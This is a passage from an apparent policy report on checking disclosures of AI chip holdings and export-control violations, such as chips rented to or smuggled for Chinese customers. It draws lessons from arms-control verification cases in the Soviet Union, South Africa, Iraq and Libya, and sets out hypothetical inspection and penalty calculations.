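Megaspeed's business with Chinese customers would have left many of the same traces whether it rented chips to them in Malaysia or sent the chips on to China. Renting was generally legal before BIS's November 2026 rule, while sending the chips to China required a US licence.

| Evidence | Chips rented out in Malaysia | Chips sent on to China |
|---|---|---|
| Import papers | Show the chips entering Malaysia | The same |
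| Payments | Come from a Chinese customer or its affiliate | Could look the same |
| Malaysian re-export permits | None | None, if the chips left before July 2025 or left illegally afterwards |
| Electricity at the site | Rises as the chips start work | Stays low |
| Serial numbers at the site | Match the suppliers' records | Are missing |

Journalists and foreign officials can often obtain the first two kinds of evidence. The last two kinds, which distinguish the cases, are inside a landlord's buildings and a tenant's racks. Even low electricity use is ambiguous, because the chips may be in storage.

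Nvidia had some of the missing information. The Straits Times reports that Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide certain details about their customers and caps their Chinese business at 49% of the services they offer. The cap keeps a partner just below the point at which BIS says a Chinese customer becomes the primary user of a data centre. But a percentage of services does not cover chips that aren't providing any. A company could truthfully report that Chinese customers used 40% of its cloud while half of the chips it had imported were somewhere else.

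## Judging a unilateral disclosure and what may remain

Governments sometimes receive information they did not demand. A company may report chips it supplied without a licence, or a state may admit that an ally holds more computing power than anyone had counted. Arms inspectors judge such a declaration by its correctness (whether what it states is true) and its completeness (whether it leaves anything out). Correctness is easier to test, because inspectors know from the declaration where to look. A company that declares 10,000 chips in Malaysia can show an inspector all 10,000 and still have 5,000 undeclared chips in Thailand.

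An official who receives a disclosure can work through five steps:

1. Establish what the holder disclosed, for what date, and why it came forward now. A holder that fears exposure may admit only what others are about to find.
2. Test correctness by comparing the listed items with serial numbers, measurements and records made at the time.
3. Test completeness by building a separate total from suppliers' records and other evidence that the holder doesn't control.
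4. Bound the remainder by working out how much could still be missing.
5. Decide on a response that fits the possible remainder and the holder's conduct.

Inspectors have faced these problems with missiles, nuclear material, and chemical and biological weapons.

### Soviet missiles in three allied countries

The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to declare and destroy its SS-23 missiles. It declared 200 when it signed in December 1987 and raised the figure to 239 when the treaty took effect. In October 1989 it said it had finished destroying them, according to *The SS-23 Issue*, a statement by Hyde (1990), the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee. Five months later, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that East Germany had secretly held 24 more.

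Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also had 24 each, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). On that count, the three allies held 72 missiles, nearly a quarter of all the SS-23s then known. *Bulgaria Reaffirms Plan to Destroy SS-23 Missiles* (Ivanova, 2002) gives 73 rather than 72, and an Arms Control Association report from 2000 also lists Poland and Hungary as recipients.

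Moscow replied that it had no duty to destroy the missiles or report where they were, because it had transferred them before signing the treaty and its allies were not parties. The Los Angeles Times reported that Washington considered this explanation probably accurate but unsatisfactory. American officials accused Moscow of bad faith, because in 1987 it had demanded that West Germany give up its Pershings. If the Soviet account was true, the declaration met the treaty's terms but still gave Washington a false picture of how many missiles existed.

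The number of missiles became clearer as the East European governments became more open. Hyde reported that local officials at first suggested as many as 100, and that later estimates fell below 50. American intelligence had not suspected any of the transfers, so it had little to check either figure against. Once the new governments gave their own counts and began destroying the missiles, outsiders no longer had to rely on Moscow.

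The date of the transfers remained uncertain. RFE/RL puts them "probably in 1986", but a commentary in the Los Angeles Times called the Soviet claim about timing unprovable. Hyde thought old intelligence was unlikely to settle it, since nobody had been looking for the missiles. President George H. W. Bush sent Congress a special report on the matter in February 1991 (Bush 1991, *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance*). *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford 2020), a State Department retrospective, lists the SS-23s among the early INF problems that the two sides eventually resolved.

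It took 12 years to get rid of the missiles. Germany and the Czech Republic destroyed theirs in the 1990s, but Bulgaria and Slovakia cited cost, the environment and national security as reasons to keep some. Slovakia destroyed its last ones on 27 October 2000. The United States paid the bill of about $300,000 and sent an official to watch, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Slovakia Destroys SS-23 Missiles* (2000). Bulgaria agreed to destroy its missiles after the US Embassy warned that they would block its entry to NATO, and it finished on 30 October 2002, according to BTA's *October 30, 2002*.

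### South Africa's dismantled nuclear weapons

South Africa joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an inventory of its nuclear material that autumn. The country had no duty to reveal past work on weapons. The agency's member states asked it to do more than check the list, and it responded with its *Report on the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations* (1992). The agency found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete.

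On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) describes a programme of seven devices, six of them completed. Inspectors already had reason to suspect a weapons programme because they had seen a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal. Waldo Stumpf, the head of the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, said the government had delayed disclosure because it feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

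South Africa said it had destroyed all the weapon components, drawings and software, according to an archived briefing, *South Africa* (2023). Inspectors could no longer count the devices. But each had needed highly enriched uranium, and South Africa still had the uranium and the operating records of the plant that made it.

Those records limit what a state could be hiding, as an invented example shows. Suppose a plant took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains about 711 kilograms of uranium-235, the type needed for a bomb. If the plant's waste contains 300 kilograms, its products should contain about 411. If the state declared only 400, 11 kilograms would be unexplained, but the gap might just be an error if the waste measurement could be off by 15 kilograms. One of these bombs needed roughly 50 kilograms of enriched uranium, so the inspectors could still be fairly confident that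 too little was missing to make another.

The IAEA team had begun this work in November 1991, using uranium accounts kept while the plants were running and measurements of the material. After de Klerk's announcement, the agency added nuclear-weapons experts. South Africa invited the team to every site connected with the programme, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), a paper from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. The loss of the drawings mattered less because the uranium accounts gave inspectors a separate way to check South Africa's claims.

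The 1992 finding is still a useful warning. The agency had tested whether South Africa had declared its uranium, and its conclusion seems to have been right, but the public did not learn from it that the uranium had once been inside bombs.

### Iraq's unrecorded destruction

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges over 150 kilometres, and to let inspectors supervise their destruction. A special commission, UNSCOM, ran the inspections until 1998, and its successor, UNMOVIC, ran them from late 2002 until the American-led invasion of March 2003.

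Iraq declared 48 missiles in 1991. The next year it admitted that it had kept back 85 others and claimed to have destroyed them in secret, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006). Its first declaration thus covered little more than a third of the force. In a 1997 letter, Iraq told the Security Council that the destruction had been "entirely unrecorded" (quoted in an UNSCOM presentation reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2008).

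The presentation explains how inspectors tested Iraq's claims about destroying weapons. Iraq said it had destroyed 15 missile warheads at Nibai on 9 July 1991 and produced a document to prove it. An aerial photograph from that day showed no warheads and no sign of destruction. Iraq also said it had destroyed some launchers in July 1991, but changed the date to October after inspectors checked their photographs. It had coached staff to support the false date in interviews for six years. Other parts of its account proved correct, so inspectors had to check each claim separately.

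Iraq's missiles were the easiest of its weapons to account for. Inspectors dug up fragments and compared their serial numbers with a list from the country that had supplied the missiles. By 1997 they could account for 817 of the 819 Scud missiles Iraq had imported. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reached the same number.

There was no such list for the biological weapons. When inspectors first visited Al Hakam, the main production site, in September 1991, they noticed air defences, bunkers and other oddities, but their samples tested negative and they found no proof. Foreign governments suggested other suspicious sites, none of which had been part of the programme. Iraq finally admitted large-scale production in July 1995, after inspectors asked what had happened to the growth media it had imported to feed bacteria. The next month Hussein Kamel, who had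 run Iraq's military industries, defected. Iraq then turned over more documents and admitted using two more sites.

It also admitted filling 157 aerial bombs with biological agents and said it had destroyed them all. By March 2003 inspectors had verified 128 from remains in the ground. They could not account for the other 29, though samples suggested that any agent left in them would no longer be dangerous.

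UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* reports 731 inspections at 411 sites in under four months. More inspections could not replace the destruction records that Iraq had never made. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, records that Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, thought Iraq should have answered the open questions with evidence. It also records that UNSCOM had earlier said "not much" remained unknown, but that even a few missiles with biological warheads would be a grave danger.

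Nobody found stockpiles in Iraq after the 2003 invasion. UNMOVIC concluded in 2006 that Iraq had apparently declared the vast majority of its remaining chemical weapons, and that inspectors had found them and overseen their destruction. It could not determine what had happened to about 500 chemical shells that Iraq said it had lost, because former officials contradicted one another. Iraq's position by 2003 was probably closer to the truth than its critics believed, but Iraq had lied too often and destroyed too much evidence to show this.

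### Libya's second declaration

Libya agreed in December 2003 to give up its unconventional weapons. In 2004 it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent and more than 3,500 empty bombs. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checked the declared stock and watched Libya destroy part of it.

UNMOVIC later contrasted Iraq with Libya and South Africa, where inspections had gone smoothly and inspectors had accepted the declarations. But Libya's declaration had omitted more than 500 artillery shells filled with mustard agent, which the new government declared after rebels overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. OPCW inspectors examined the shells in January 2012, and Libya had destroyed them by early 2014.

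The newly declared mustard agent came to only about 5% of the original quantity, so the 2004 declaration was nearly complete by weight. But it had omitted all filled munitions, the part of the stock that soldiers could have used at once.

In both Libya and East Germany, the truth came out after a change of government. The new leaders had no reason to protect their predecessors' secrets and had something to gain from a clean start. Inspectors can't plan for a change of government, but they can keep a file open after a smooth first inspection and ask again when people who knew about the programme leave office.

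### How far an unsuccessful search should reassure

Suppose officials think a disclosure has a 30% chance of leaving something out. They run a search that would have a 40% chance of finding a hidden remainder if there were one, and it finds nothing.

Out of 1,000 disclosures like this one, 300 would leave something hidden. The search would expose 120 of those and find nothing in the other 180 or in the 700 honest cases. If officials find nothing, the disclosure is one of those 880 cases, of which 180 leave something hidden, so the chance of a hidden remainder has fallen from 30% to about 20%.

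What happens next depends on the kind of evidence officials collect. In the table, a records check is assumed to show a discrepancy in 70% of dishonest cases and, because of bookkeeping mistakes, in 10% of honest ones.

| Evidence after the first search | Chance of a hidden remainder |
|---|---|
| Five more visits to the same sites find nothing | Still about 20% |
| A search of different places, just as effective, finds nothing | 13% |
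| Suppliers' and payment records match the declaration | 8% |
| The records match, and interviews that would expose half the remaining cases reveal nothing | 4% |
| The records do not match | 64% |
| The holder destroyed the records, which dishonest holders do twice as often | 34% |

Repeated visits add little if the first search failed because the chips were somewhere else. They help more when a holder might move chips back and forth, or when inspectors use a new technique. Inspectors visited Iraq's Al Dawrah vaccine plant from 1991 to 1995 without sampling the equipment extensively, and they missed the biological work there. UNMOVIC thought better sampling could have found evidence earlier.

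Records and interviews are more informative than site searches because they can point to places that nobody has searched. They can also raise suspicion, which a search that finds nothing seldom does. A supplier's list is better evidence than the holder's own accounts, and a former employee may be more candid than a current one whom managers have coached.

These percentages depend on guesses about how often dishonest holders hide things and how good each search is. If officials had started with an estimate of 60%, the same unsuccessful search would have lowered it to 47%. Two governments can therefore read the same inspection report and reasonably disagree. It helps if they state their starting estimates before the inspection, when neither knows the result.

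### Checking a company's disclosure

In 2026 BIS twice pointed companies to its procedure for voluntary self-disclosure. A company tells BIS that it may have broken the rules, then investigates and sends a full account, normally within 180 days. BIS recommends that the investigation cover the previous five years. The company gets credit only if it notifies BIS before the government has learned much the same facts from another source and opened an inquiry.

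Why an operator comes forward matters here too. Suppliers now have to ask data centres about their customers, so an operator that reports a Chinese tenant in early 2027 may be admitting only what its supplier already knows.

Suppose a company discloses that its Malaysian subsidiary received 10,000 H100s without a required licence. Auditors find all 10,000, so the disclosure is correct. BIS then gets serial number lists from the server makers showing 11,500 chips delivered to the subsidiary and its affiliates.

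| What the suppliers' lists show | Chips |
|---|---|
| Delivered | 11,500 |
| Disclosed, and found on site | 10,000 |
| Found in a second data centre that the company had not mentioned | 900 |
| Returned to the maker, with matching repair records | 400 |
| No trace | 200 |

The disclosure left out 1,500 chips, and auditors have explained all but 200. The number unexplained could be higher, because the company might also have bought chips from resellers who are not on the lists. The auditors would next look for payments to resellers, electricity use that the known chips don't explain, and contracts for space in other buildings. The company also needs to explain why it left out the 900 chips in the second data centre. If it misread its ownership chart, officials might treat the omission as a mistake. An instruction to staff not to mention the site would be much more serious.

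An audit that the company commissions, like the inventory Megaspeed announced in November 2026, can do much of this checking. Its value depends on who sets the scope. Auditors who receive only the client's asset register will mostly confirm what it lists. BIS could ask that the auditors get sales records directly from suppliers, choose which sites to visit, speak to former staff and report what they couldn't resolve.

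A company that discloses also takes a practical risk. Under US export rules, anyone who knows that an item was exported illegally generally may not service, store or use it without permission. A report about 10,000 chips could therefore force a data centre to stop running them. In May 2026, BIS gave operators a reprieve that lowered this risk. It could have asked for an inventory in return.

### Does leniency bring out the truth?

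Under guidelines that BIS revised in 2024, voluntary disclosure roughly halves the starting point for a civil fine. BIS also treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a serious violation as a reason for a heavier penalty.

A company that cares only about fines will disclose a violation only if the reduced fine is smaller than the fine it expects from staying silent. If the full fine is $100 million and disclosure halves it, the company saves money by disclosing only if it thinks the chance of detection is above 50%. Epoch AI's median guess was that investigators had detected 25% of chip smuggling. At that rate, the expected fine for silence is $25 million, half the fine for disclosing. To make disclosure cheaper, BIS would have to cut the fine for companies that disclose by more than three-quarters, more than double the fine for those that don't, or catch more violators.

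Companies have other things to lose, including their reputation and their supply of chips, so the real threshold is probably lower. A reward for informants would lower it further, because managers could no longer count on their staff to keep quiet.

Two cases show how much penalties can vary. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than $1.1 billion of drives without the required licences. It had not disclosed the sales voluntarily. In 2024 the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries paid $500,000 for sending $17.1 million of wafers to a blacklisted Chinese company, after reporting the shipments itself. Seagate's fine was about 27% of the value of its sales, compared with about 3% for GlobalFoundries. Disclosure does not explain the whole difference, since Seagate continued its sales for about a year and GlobalFoundries blamed a data-entry error.

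BIS officials said that reports of serious violations increased after they announced in 2023 that choosing not to report one would count against a company. The increase is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for the policy because nobody knows how many companies still chose not to report. The United States had also imposed sweeping new controls on Russia and China in 2022, so there were more rules to break and more violations to report.

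Leniency can also reward concealment. If a company earns $40 million from an illegal rental and is fined $20 million after disclosing it, the company still profits from breaking the law. A fine for a disclosed violation should therefore at least take away the profit.

Another danger is that a company will disclose its chips in stages, as Iraq did with its work on the nerve agent VX. Iraq first said that it had only researched VX in a laboratory. By 1995 UNSCOM had uncovered evidence of much wider work, and in 1996 Iraq admitted making 3.9 tonnes. A company could report 600 chips, wait to see what investigators find, and report another 400 when it has to. BIS could discourage this by giving the discount only for chips the company lists before investigators find them, and by withdrawing it for the first 600 if the company left out the others on purpose. An honest company that finds more chips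 during its own review should keep the discount, or it will have a reason to stop looking.

### When a government reveals an ally's computing power

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to declare their AI computing power, and Washington tells Beijing about 50,000 uncounted chips hosted by an ally. China would want to know whether Washington sent the chips before or after the baseline date, and who can use them. It should also ask about every other ally at the same time. In 1990, East Germany announced its own missiles, and Washington learned of those in Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria only after asking.

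The ally's confirmation would be useful because the ally holds customs and electricity records that Washington may not have. But their agreement is weak evidence if the two governments depend on each other. China would learn more from the server makers' delivery records, or from a visit to a site of its choice. The ally might refuse a visit, particularly if its army used the chips.

A disclosure about model weights would leave more doubt. The closest parallel in these cases is the bacteria Iraq bought for its biological programme. In 1991 it told inspectors it had imported 103 vials and handed over 90 of them unopened. The other 13 were hard to account for because scientists can grow large amounts from one vial and share cultures with other laboratories. UNMOVIC judged it virtually impossible to account for everything grown from the opened vials. Copies of a model are just as hard to account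 for, so a government that reveals one copy in an allied country has shown little about how many others exist.

Revealing an ally's holdings can also hurt the government that does it. Washington would be admitting that its earlier total was wrong and exposing the ally to pressure. If China responded to every correction by accusing it of cheating, Washington would have a reason to stay silent next time. An agreement could let either side correct its figures without penalty for a set period, perhaps 90 days after the first declarations, and require an explanation for any later correction.

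### Choosing a response to an open remainder

| Response | When it fits | What it does about missing chips | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty | The holder came forward early and outside records support its account | Gives others a reason to come forward | Partial disclosure, or profit from the violation |
| Licence conditions | The holder still wants new chips | Makes each new delivery depend on records and access | Little influence once the holder stops buying |
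| Listing | There is evidence of deliberate concealment | Cuts off legal supply, but does not find the chips | The holder stops cooperating |
| Continuing inspection | The holder could expand or reuse what remains | Makes hidden use harder and riskier | Cost, and loss of access if the host objects |
| A margin built into the limit | A small remainder may never have an explanation | Keeps the likely total under the limit | Honest parties give up some capacity |

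South Africa faced no punishment for its past weapons, and its openness about sites and records made this near-amnesty easier to defend. In Bulgaria's case, NATO membership worked like a licence condition, because the government wanted it and only the other side could offer it. American money alone had not persuaded earlier governments.

Governments can also reduce the danger from a holding before it is removed. By 1997 the United States had persuaded the owners of the SS-23s to destroy the sections that would have let the missiles carry nuclear warheads. Officials who can't yet recover a cluster of undeclared chips could similarly ask the operator to disconnect the fast links that a large training run needs.

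Listing is quick, and BIS can do it without the holder's consent, but it gives up much of the influence that might have produced the missing records. It makes most sense when the holder has refused to cooperate or would use new chips in the same way. BIS could offer to remove a company from the list if it accounts for its past purchases, which would give the company some reason to keep talking.

Continuing inspection worked better in Iraq than it seemed to at the time. Iraq hid some missile projects in 1992 and 1993, but stopped them once regular monitoring began. While the inspectors were away from 1999 to 2002, it developed two new missiles, and both exceeded the permitted range in tests. Monitoring can therefore limit what a holder does next even if nobody explains its past activities. Inspectors in an AI agreement would have to monitor computing as well as buildings.

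The parties can allow for remaining doubt by building a margin into the limits. If an agreement allows each side 1 million H100-equivalents and analysts think that one side could be hiding up to 60,000, the parties could set that side's declared limit at 940,000. The margin should cover the full 60,000 even if officials put the chance of a hidden cluster at only 20%, because a margin of 12,000 (20% of 60,000) would be too small if the cluster existed. If the state later produced records showing where 40,000 of the chips had gone, its limit could rise to 980,000, so it would gain directly from keeping good records.

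Parties should also agree in advance what evidence would close a case. UNMOVIC warned that "proving the negative is a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections", and Iraq complained that inspectors would always ask for more. The parties could agree, for example, to close a case once suppliers' records account for 99% of deliveries, former staff have given interviews and two years of monitoring have found nothing new. For a buyer of 100,000 chips, that would still leave up to 1,000 unexplained, more than enough to cross BIS's threshold for rented computing, so the parties would need to set the percentage according to the size of the holding.
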